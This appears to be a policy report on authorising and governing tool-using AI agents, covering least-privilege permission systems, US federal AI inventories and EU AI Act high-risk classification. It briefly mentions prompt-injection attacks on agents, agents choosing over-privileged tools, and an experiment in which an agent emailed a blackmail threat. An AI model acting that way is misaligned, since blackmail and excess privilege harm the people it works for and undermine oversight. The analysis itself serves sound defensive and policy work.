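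The 84.4% also counts permissions that the system should not have removed, so it overstates the benefit. No agent carried out these tasks. Noyan compared the predicted permissions with the correct ones, whereas an agent in Progent or Sapien could sometimes recover from a refusal by trying another call. Such results are hard to compare without common measures, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reporting wrongful refusals and the burden on users alongside the attacks blocked.

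Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, found a similar trade-off. Their system, developed at the company Accentrust, checks whether the user's request justifies a call that the standing policy already allows. In 306 trials, it let no unsafe action run to completion, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates between 9% and 27%. The adjustment that eliminated these drafts made the system much less useful.

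Without restrictions, agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time. *SkillScope* (2026) found a similar problem in agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code. Of the 68,312 skills it examined, 6,590 could do more than their tasks required.

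In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid unnecessary authority, which raised the share of test runs it completed safely from 64% to 98%. They still recommend keeping permission checks outside the model.

### Limits on autonomy by domain

Some researchers would also limit how independently an agent may work, with stricter limits in riskier fields. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure an agent's "agency" separately from its intelligence. They propose three dimensions:

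- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent sticks to its own preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles.

Developers would measure each trait by training simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise it in the model's internal activity. They would then shift that activity to turn the trait up or down. An agent for critical infrastructure might have low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Regulators could require tests before deployment, set limits for each domain, and impose a ceiling on all agents. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency.

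Boddy and Joseph present this as a hypothesis and report no experiments, so it is too early to write such limits into law. Their approach also still needs a list of uses, because a regulator has to know an agent's domain before applying the limit for that domain. They suggest the AI Act's risk categories as a guide. The staff ranking would probably stay within any limit they intend, since the manager gives a clear instruction and the agent only has to read some tickets and write a page.

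A cruder limit on autonomy is available now. The Singapore Consensus recommends that organisations deploying agents require fresh authorisation before an agent acts outside its scope. The help-desk policy similarly requires the agent to ask a technician before it sends a reply.

### Tools that can do almost anything

Permission rules work best on tools that do one thing. Tiffany and colleagues contrast a payment tool, which takes a recipient and an amount, with a tool that runs any Python program. A checker can compare the recipient and amount with the user's request, but it can't use a simple rule to determine what an arbitrary program will do.

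Tiffany and colleagues therefore withheld the Python tool from every agent in the long tasks, including those without a policy, although a handful of tasks would have used it. For Sapien, they also required rules on which commands the agent could run in the terminal, the program that accepts typed commands. So we can learn little from their results about an agent with an unrestricted code interpreter. This is a serious gap because many agents mainly write and run code. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* had three tools for reading and changing files and a fourth that ran commands. A policy that allows any command also does little to restrict what the agent does to the files.

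A browser causes a similar problem because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same click may open an email or delete one. A rule about where the agent may click would therefore be useless. If the user has logged in to a bank and a mailbox, an agent with free use of the browser can potentially do anything the user could do there.

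Meng and colleagues propose checking the requests that the browser sends to websites instead of the clicks. A request to add a security key to an account has a recognisable form, whichever button produced it. But somebody has to describe what each request does, and Meng and colleagues expect websites' developers or security teams to publish these descriptions. If a site has such a description, an organisation can let an agent comment on a software issue without letting it change the account. On other sites, the organisation can still restrict which addresses the agent may visit, but this gives it little control over what the agent does there.

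An organisation can often replace a broad tool with several narrow ones. The help-desk agent doesn't need a browser or a code interpreter. But narrower tools make an agent less general, and its generality is usually what made it attractive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that this is why developers are tempted to provide many tools and credentials from the start.

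### The same calls for a different purpose

The help-desk policy allows only narrow tools, but a manager can still use the agent to rank the staff. The agent asks to read the tickets, which the policy allows, and then writes the ranking as its final answer. The checker never examines that answer because it isn't a tool call. The seven-day limit would block a request for last quarter's tickets, but the department chose that limit for its weekly summary. The agent could still rank the staff on last week's tickets, which would probably be less fair than using the whole quarter's because there would be fewer cases.

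Writing a new policy for each task doesn't solve this. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien does not check whether the user's request is acceptable. If the manager asks for a ranking, a language model will write a policy that permits what the ranking needs. Zhu and Wang's additional check has the same limitation, since a request to rank technicians does justify reading their tickets. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that no per-task policy can override. Such rules would preserve the seven-day limit but still allow the shorter ranking.

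The test results therefore have little bearing on the manager's request. The tests measure how well a system protects the user from outsiders and from the agent's mistakes, but in the manager's case the user changed the purpose. Shi and colleagues even excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steered an agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because booking either hotel was a proper use of the tool.

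Limits on data can do better. The weekly summary doesn't need the technicians' names, so the department could remove them, including those in message signatures, before the tickets reach the agent. The agent could then no longer produce a ranking by name. This works when the forbidden purpose needs information that the permitted one does not. If the department later wants the agent to assign each fault to a suitable technician, the agent will need the names and could again use them to produce a ranking.

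Tschantz and colleagues argue more generally that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can model the available actions as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action has uncertain results and earns a score for how well it serves the purpose. The auditor then works out which plans have the highest expected total score. If none of these plans contains the action that took place, the action was not for that purpose.

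At the help desk, this test might expose an agent that searches for tickets by technician when a summary needs them only by date. But if the agent reads the week's tickets once, it could be doing so for either the summary or the ranking. The test can sometimes prove that someone broke a purpose rule, but it can't prove that they followed it when the same actions serve both purposes.

### What tool permissions can replace

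When an entry on a use list describes an action, a tool permission works better. Permissions can enforce "drafts replies but does not send them" or a ban on changing the staff directory whether or not the manager has read the list. They also limit the damage when an agent pursues an approved goal in a way nobody considered. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the agent could not have emailed its threat if it had been able to read the company's email but not send any.

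The company can't use permissions to decide whether it should evaluate its technicians with AI, or what safeguards it would owe them if it did. Under the AI Act, those safeguards depend on the system's intended purpose, which can differ between two systems with identical permissions. Someone still has to examine a new purpose even when it requires no new tool.

A company also can't write sensible permissions without first describing the work, because least privilege means granting only the access a particular task requires. Noyan's rules against risky combinations of permissions came from a written company policy that described what each department did. One rule stopped two of the six departments from combining database access with outside email and exempted the other four, including Finance, whose staff write to auditors and suppliers. Without the policy's description of each department's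 work, nobody could have told whether the combination was a risk or part of the job.

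## What the US federal inventories record and miss

US federal agencies publish an inventory of the work they give to AI, which has 3,611 entries for 2025. The inventory doesn't authorise any of these uses, but it is a fair test of whether a large organisation knows what it uses AI for, which governing by use depends on.

### The rules behind the inventory

In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to inventory their AI, and Congress made the requirement law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the rules for federal AI that OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024 with Vought's memorandum, which replaced them in April 2025. They find more continuity than change, though Friedler contributed to the earlier rules and may be inclined to see their influence.

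Both memoranda require agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish their AI uses, and stop any risky use that lacks the required safeguards. The 2025 version merges two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact" AI. It also drops agencies' duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to let people opt out of such decisions.

For the 2025 inventories, agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December and publish them by 28 January 2026. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a government shutdown delayed the publication date by almost two months. OMB combined the agencies' lists into a single file in April. A use that an agency has abandoned stays on the list for one more year, marked as retired.

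Besides the Defense Department and the intelligence community, the rules exempt AI in national security systems and most research. Agencies must still list research if they want to turn it into an application for their own use, have already agreed to put it into operation, or let it significantly influence decisions about individuals. They can withhold entries from the public where the law allows, but OMB forbids them to do so just to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counts 24 withheld entries for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes a less official gap in the inventories, which do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project.

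### Extra duties for high-impact uses

For a high-impact use, Vought requires an agency to:

- test the AI before deploying it;
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
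- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop any use that didn't follow them. An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Finally, an official can document that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition.

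The monitoring duty is the closest the memorandum comes to a rule against scope creep. Agencies must design their monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment and changes in the context of use. Vought also names inappropriate repurposing as a source of risk. But the duty starts only once an agency has classified the use as high-impact. An agent that summarises help-desk tickets would normally fall outside that category, so the memorandum doesn't require anyone to check whether managers have started using it to rank the technicians. The duty would cover the ranking only after someone had noticed it and classified it as high-impact.

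### Reporting common uses in bulk

Agencies must list most AI uses individually, including all high-impact ones. But for AI that relies on off-the-shelf commercial products, OMB calls it "impracticable to require individualized reporting for all instances". Agencies can't legally omit these uses, so once a year they certify which of the twenty common uses they have. They can report a use once even if it occurs in many offices.

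OMB's position is reasonable, because agencies could not keep up if they had to write an entry for everything employees did with a chatbot. FedScoop reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An inventory of everything those employees did with it would be too long to be useful.

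The twenty entries describe activities without specifying what the software can access or what it can do without approval. "Generating code using AI" covers both a program that suggests the next line to a programmer and a commercial coding agent that writes a program, runs it, and changes files across an agency's network. Another entry, for managing or implementing security controls on information systems, could cover a filter that flags suspicious messages or an agent that can lock employees out of their accounts.

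One general-purpose agent can also fall under many entries. With a mailbox, a browser and a code interpreter, it could sort an official's email, draft a briefing, book a hotel, write code and schedule a social media post. All five activities are on the list, and the agency could truthfully certify each of them, but a reader of the certification couldn't tell that the same agent did them all. An agent that both reads outsiders' email and posts to an agency's public account has a risk that neither activity has alone, because someone could email it an instruction to publish something.

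The published lists of common uses are correspondingly thin. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes its individual entries in a 131-kilobyte file and its consolidated inventory in a 2.4-kilobyte file, roughly a page of text. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* is more informative because its consolidated list gives the estimated number of licences for each category of use. Licence counts give some idea of how many employees can use a product, but they don't show what those employees have connected it to.

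### What the form asks about an agent

For an individual entry, agencies use OMB's form to describe the problem they want the AI to solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. They also answer questions about its stage of development, supplier, data, use of personal information and custom code. For deployed high-impact uses, they answer a second set of questions about safeguards.

The inventories have no field for the tools a system can call, its permissions, or the actions it can take without a person's approval. A careful official might mention under "outputs" that an agent sends email. A system's security authorisation paperwork may well describe what it can access, but the inventory records only that the authorisation exists and which system it covers. Two help-desk agents could therefore have identical entries even if one can only read tickets and the other can reset passwords.

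It is also hard to find out how many of the 3,611 entries are agents. The form has a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification", but OMB's guidance doesn't list the choices. The tallies by Brookings, FedScoop and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* sort entries by agency, purpose and impact, among other things, but none counts agents. Government Executive found 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, but these don't show how many entries are agents either, because companies sell both chatbots and agents under those names.

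The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had a similar problem with generative AI. Its auditors looked for generative uses in the 2023 and 2024 inventories by reading the names and summaries of entries, then asked agencies to check the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so the auditors relied on their own reading of its entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 32 generative uses across eleven agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Counting agents would probably require the same kind of review. Even a clear label might not be enough, because Brookings found that some agencies had listed the same tool several times with different AI classifications.

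### How many uses there are

News reports and researchers disagree about several basic totals. The differences seem to come from what they counted and when.

| Figure | Versions | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2024 | 1,757 or 2,133 | An early count, and a later one covering more agencies |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | 105% or 69% | Each version starts from a different 2024 total |
| Agencies in 2025 | 56 or 41 | All agencies that submitted something, or only those with individual entries |
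| Deployed and pilot uses in 2025 | 1,818 or 1,480 | The higher figure includes 338 uses with no recorded stage |

In mid-January 2025, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, announced in *AI in Action* more than 1,700 federal AI uses for 2024, from 37 agencies. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 from 41 agencies. Government Executive uses the lower total, which looks like an early one, and concludes that federal AI uses more than doubled. Brookings' growth figure of 69% fits the later total, which is the better baseline because it is more complete.

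Government Executive also counts 56 agencies for 2025, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The other fifteen may have certified only common uses or declared that they use no AI, since OMB's rules allow both. For the last row, Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses. That equals the total minus the retired uses and those still in development. The independent register records only 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots.

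The inventory can grow without a matching growth in AI use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase over the later 2024 total. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development uses. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, while others had not.

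In December 2023 GAO recommended that fifteen agencies complete their inventories and bring them into line with the guidance. When it reviewed nine of those agencies in July 2025, all nine recommendations were still open, and it found duplicate entries and empty fields in the data. GAO still considered the inventories reliable enough for a general overview, which seems about right, since they can show that federal AI use is growing quickly but not precisely how quickly.

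### Who gets the high-impact label

Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, up from 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before. The share of uses with these labels fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which labelled only one of its 425 entries high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which has the largest inventory, has two.

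Brookings investigated whether agencies had used the change of category to relabel risky uses. It matched more than 1,000 entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort through threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis.

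These results suggest that agencies mostly kept their earlier judgements, but the comparison is incomplete. Some agencies don't give their uses permanent identification numbers, so a use that changed its name dropped out. Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, or about 60%. Matching by name also can't reveal scope creep. If an agent took on riskier work but kept its old name and label, its two entries would look consistent.

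Brookings describes the 2024 test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a broader test than whether AI is a principal basis for it. The change may be less sharp than this suggests, since Friedler and Selbst quote the 2024 memorandum as already using the phrase "principal basis". But agencies clearly struggle to apply the phrase consistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement ruled out the high-impact label when AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection applied the label even though it noted that AI wasn't the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

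Agencies placed 110 uses in the presumed high-impact categories, then decided they did not qualify. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition of high impact was "extremely narrow". Friedler told the outlet that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI often informs a person who makes the final decision, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much the AI contributed. Friedler would rather ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would bring in many more uses, including some where the AI did little more than organize a file.

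The choice of test for high-impact AI can affect a whole field of work. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Kupor concludes in guidance on hiring that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. An agent that compares applicants might then never trigger the monitoring duty, even though its output could influence every official who reads it.

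### What agencies disclose about safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure includes uses where the agency reported that a safeguard was still "in process". The independent *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks the answers down by safeguard. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was complete for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and in progress for another 82. They reported an established appeal process for 16. For each safeguard, about 71% of entries had no answer.

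The register's percentages make agencies look worse than they should because they include pilots and uses in development, for which agencies did not have to answer these questions. Brookings' figure is fairer because it covers only deployed uses. Even there, a blank field shows only that an agency didn't report the work, which it may still have done.

Agencies can also point out that they had until April 2026 to adopt the practices, and that most of them published their lists earlier. That reasonably excuses some gaps, but Friedler and Selbst note that the Biden memorandum had already set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for much the same practices, so agencies had known about them for over a year.

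Several agencies revised their lists around the April deadline. FedScoop reports that some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label from certain uses. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, first released in February 2026, has files dated April and May. OMB's combined file dates from mid-April, so an agency's own list is a better source for checking a particular use.

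### Transparency and constraint

A defender of the inventory could say that most of this criticism is irrelevant to its purpose. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* presents the data as a way to provide transparency, and nobody should expect a public record to stop an agent from doing something. On this view, the inventory succeeds if outsiders learn things they would not otherwise know.

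By that standard the inventories have had some success. Brookings could find the downgraded law-enforcement uses and the conflicting labels for the prisoner tool because agencies had published them. Reporters could ask NASA why its list had grown so much. But transparency can decline even as the number of entries rises. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that its 2025 entries were less detailed. The defence is weakest for general-purpose agents, since neither the bulk certifications nor the form for individual entries requires agencies to describe an agent's capabilities.

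Besides transparency, the requirement is meant to support coordination between agencies and the responsible and lawful use of AI, according to GAO. The inventory could encourage lawful use indirectly, by making it awkward for an agency to publish a high-impact use with no safeguards. There is only modest evidence of this so far. Some agencies supplied missing details when the deadline came, but others removed the high-impact label that made the safeguards mandatory. Some of those removals may have been correct. Neither FedScoop nor Brookings describes an agency that stopped using a system because it lacked the required safeguards, although the inventory lists 314 retired uses, some of which may have ended for that reason.

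The firmer limits on what federal employees do with AI come from other rules. All twelve agencies that GAO studied restrict generative AI in some way. The General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security allow employees to use commercial tools only with public information, and Veterans Affairs bans using web-based services with its sensitive data. Like the data limits that could stop the help-desk agent from ranking technicians by name, these rules don't depend on anyone predicting every use. They do need constant revision, and officials at six agencies told GAO that they had trouble keeping their policies on appropriate use up to date. At the Department of Energy, the difficulty was fully defining what the technology could do. OMB's guidance hasn't solved this problem, and GAO reported in March 2026 that it did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges experts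 had identified.

An inventory can still help an agency carry out a restriction imposed by someone else. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use and surveillance, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Officials could start with the 25 mentions of Claude that Government Executive counted, most of them at the State Department and Health and Human Services. But if an office used Claude only to draft documents, the inventory might just list a common use that the agency had certified in bulk, under a description that doesn't name a supplier. The agency would have to check its software accounts to find it.

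## Whether the EU list of high-risk uses can classify a general-purpose agent

A company that puts an agent in the wrong class under the EU AI Act may sell it without the risk management, logs and human oversight that the law requires, whereas a US agency that leaves the same agent out of its inventory has a gap in its records. The Act is therefore a harder test of whether a list of uses works for agents, but there is no enforcement record yet because the duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027. The evidence so far consists of the Act's text, the European Commission's explanations of it, and one official review of the list.

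### How the Act classifies a system

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, when the product needs an independent safety assessment. Article 6(2), which matters more for office agents, covers stand-alone systems intended for a use described in Annex III.

Annex III groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. As the European Commission explains in its draft guidelines, each area contains a closed set of use cases, so belonging to an area does not by itself make a system high-risk. For example, a tool that books desks for office workers relates to employment but matches none of the employment uses.

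The provider classifies the system before selling it, and market surveillance authorities can check the result. Under Article 3(12), the provider has to use the intended purpose set out in its own documents. The European Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside it. A product is not high-risk just because its provider knows that some customers will misuse it.

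Ranking help-desk technicians fits point 4(b) of Annex III quite closely. That point covers monitoring and evaluating workers, decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. The European Commission reads "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so either is enough, even if the result doesn't affect anyone's pay. Performance includes how many tasks someone completes, how fast, and how well. The draft speaks of evaluating workers "systematically", so a manager might argue, with some force, that a single ranking request doesn't qualify. That argument would not help a supplier that sold a ranking feature, since customers would presumably use it more than once.

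Having a person check the ranking doesn't affect whether the use is on the list. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that follow from the high-risk label. The EU position is stricter than Kupor's reading of the US rules, under which an official's independent review can make a difference.

The Commission's draft guidelines also address a workaround that would suit agents well. A supplier could build one component that collects tickets, a second that calculates repair times and a third that sorts names, then argue that each is harmless. The guidelines, which mention agentic systems by name, treat such a combination as one system only if the linked actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. This stops a supplier from avoiding classification by dividing up a ranking product, but it helps much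 less when the supplier sold a general assistant and the manager combined the steps by typing a request.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system intended for an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as a drafted text.
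- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment. The Act's example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people cannot use any of them. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, including performance at work. That alone would disqualify the ranking. It would also fail the first condition, because giving people or data a score or rank involves a value judgement, and the last, because a ranking is itself an assessment.

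The weekly summary of faults probably needs no exception. The European Commission gives the similar example of a courier company whose AI tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when one goes astray. This records some information about people's work, but the monitoring is incidental, so the system falls outside point 4(b) unless the company also intends it for assessing performance.

Who receives the output can matter as much as what it contains. In another of the Commission's examples, a system that compares a worker's sales with the company average is not high-risk because it shows the result only to that worker. A help-desk agent could do the same with technicians' repair times. If someone asked the agent to send each technician's results to the manager too, the calculation would be the same, but the use would start to look like monitoring. An agent with email access would need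 only the manager's address to do this, whereas software built for one purpose might need a new feature.

A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider and penalize it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

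But registration covers only systems whose providers accept that they match an Annex III use but claim an exception. A provider that says its agent is not intended for any listed use does not have to register it. An authority searching the database for agents that might evaluate workers would therefore miss those whose providers had excluded that use in their documents.

### When a customer changes the purpose

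Under Article 25(1), a customer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations after the sale if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition explicitly covers general-purpose systems.

According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, govern data, record logs, arrange human oversight and register the system. An IT department that bought a ticket summariser would probably not expect a manager's request for a ranking to trigger these duties.

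It is unclear whether the manager's request changes the agent's intended purpose. On a literal reading it doesn't, because the provider's documents define the purpose and a typed request doesn't change them. The ranking would then be misuse of a system that is not high-risk, and nobody would have the provider's duties. On a more practical reading, an employer that adopts the agent for ranking has given it a new purpose. This reading seems better, since a general-purpose system can take on a new use without any technical change, and Article 25(1) would rarely apply to such cases on the literal reading. But the practical reading is harder to apply to a single request than to an employer's deliberate decision to use the agent for ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the point.

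Even the practical reading depends on someone at the company noticing that the use has changed, and the Act gives the company little reason to check. The Commission says in the same answers that the evolution of an AI system has, in principle, no legal implications unless the system is high-risk. Officials preparing the original proposal estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. This approach is sensible for a parcel sorter, because its use will stay the same.

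### Agents that providers describe as suitable for anything

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, address broad systems directly. The Commission had missed a February deadline, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026).

Under the draft, the European Commission considers everything a provider publishes or signs, including contracts and usage policies. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A sentence in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing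 promote them.

Four suppliers could sell the help-desk department nearly the same agent, and each supplier's version could be classified differently. No authority has ruled on such a case, so the classifications in the table are based on the draft's wording.

| How the supplier presents the agent | Likely class at sale | If the manager ranks staff |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises IT tickets; every document excludes evaluating staff | Not high-risk | The employer may take on the provider's duties |
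| Helps with any office task; no exclusions | High-risk | The supplier already has the provider's duties |
| Helps with any office task; the terms exclude evaluating staff, but an advert shows a manager comparing employees | High-risk | The supplier already has the provider's duties |
| Helps with any office task; every document clearly excludes all Annex III uses | Apparently not high-risk | The employer may take on the provider's duties |

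All three suppliers could well foresee the manager's request. For the second, this helps to bring the ranking within the intended purpose, but for the other two the ranking counts as misuse because their documents exclude it.

The draft guidelines' wording on broad systems could still change. The Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for one, though the plan is to agree it before the high-risk rules take effect. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

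The European Commission agrees with Nannini and colleagues that the Act's existing definitions cover agents in general, but it calls its own regulatory thinking about them "only preliminary". In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for future work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

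### Whether the rule rewards careful drafting

Defenders of the list can fairly say that the draft closes the easiest loophole. Without it, a supplier could advertise an agent that does everything, leave out any mention of hiring and staff evaluation, and claim that it had intended no particular use. Under the draft, that omission counts against the supplier, as does an exclusion that its sales team ignores. An inspector can also apply much of the rule without examining the model, by comparing the supplier's website with its contract.

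The draft also partly addresses the critics' concerns, because it treats a system's capabilities as evidence of its purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues complain that duties depend on a system's stated purpose while danger depends on its capabilities, and the draft makes this slightly less true of broad products.

Yet under the draft, a supplier that wants to stay out of the high-risk class mainly needs to describe the limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all materials. The passage does not require the agent to refuse an excluded request. Nannini and colleagues expected providers to exclude risky uses by technical means as well as by contract. But the supplier in the last row of the table has apparently done enough with documents alone, even if its agent ranks the technicians when asked.

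Some will object that the rule is too strict for providers that don't list excluded uses. If an assistant's intended purpose includes every feasible high-risk use, its provider would have to show that it is safe for, among other things, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and grading exams. Under the Act, compliance depends partly on the intended purpose, and it is hard to say how accurate a system should be when it is intended for almost any use. Few providers would try to meet these requirements if they could publish a list of forbidden uses instead.

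The heavier the duties on broad high-risk systems, the more suppliers will carefully exclude high-risk uses, and the more often the duties will pass to customers under Article 25(1). Defenders of the list may welcome this, since the employer knows it is ranking people and the supplier may not. That argument is persuasive for a large company that deliberately sets up an evaluation system. But a small firm would struggle to manage the risks of a model it did not build and can't inspect, and a manager who asks an agent just once to rank staff won't know that the request could count as a high-risk use.

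The final guidelines could improve on this by accepting an exclusion only when the provider takes reasonable steps to enforce it, such as training the agent to refuse to rank named employees. The manager could still get around the refusal by asking for each technician's average repair time and sorting the results in a spreadsheet. But the manager would at least learn from the refusal that the use was excluded, which they are unlikely to learn from a clause in the supplier's technical documentation.

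### The first yearly review of the list

The Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year, which should in theory catch uses the drafters missed. The first review produced the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026). The Commission consulted member states and the public and examined a database of AI incidents.

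The database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and collects incidents mostly from media reports. It held 3,791 for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission first sorted them by which part of the Act, if any, might apply:

1. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.
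2. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
3. Some concerned transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes, and others described risks that had not yet harmed anyone.
4. Around 30% seemed relevant enough to examine closely.

About two thirds of the incidents in the last group concerned practices that the Act bans or might need to ban. The remaining third fell within the eight areas of Annex III. That is roughly 380 incidents, though the Commission gives no exact count.

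A substantial portion of these already matched a listed use, such as scanning CVs or flagging people on housing benefit for fraud. Others, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, seemed less risky than the listed uses. But a "considerable number" were in a listed area without clearly matching any use in it. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, mostly involving deepfake videos and images. They belong to the area of democratic processes, but it is uncertain whether they match the listed use of influencing elections or how people vote.

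This is decent evidence that a closed list can miss harms even in areas that legislators had singled out. It is weaker evidence about agents, which the European Commission does not discuss in the review. The closest it comes is a member state's suggestion to ban AI intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws sufficiently covered such AI but will keep watching the matter. The published results sort incidents by legal category, not by type of system, so readers can't tell whether any involved an agent.

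The European Commission's draft guidelines, published at almost the same time, partly clarify the election use. They treat a chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters as high-risk, but not software that only drafts political slogans for a party to review and deliver. The exclusion for slogan-drafting software depends on the system not distributing what it writes, so an agent that also posts the slogans itself would not qualify for it. This is a rare case where permission to take an action could help decide the legal class.

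The Commission acknowledges that the review's database is incomplete and partly unverified, covers the whole world and gives only short summaries. The results therefore use phrases like "considerable number" instead of percentages. Some incidents lacked the detail needed to classify them. The high-risk rules were also not yet in force, so nobody could assess how well they worked.

The database is also built from media reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than about a manager who privately ranks eight technicians. Cases like the manager's could be common even if the database contains few of them. Since the data stop in May 2025, a year before publication, the review does not cover what agents have done since.

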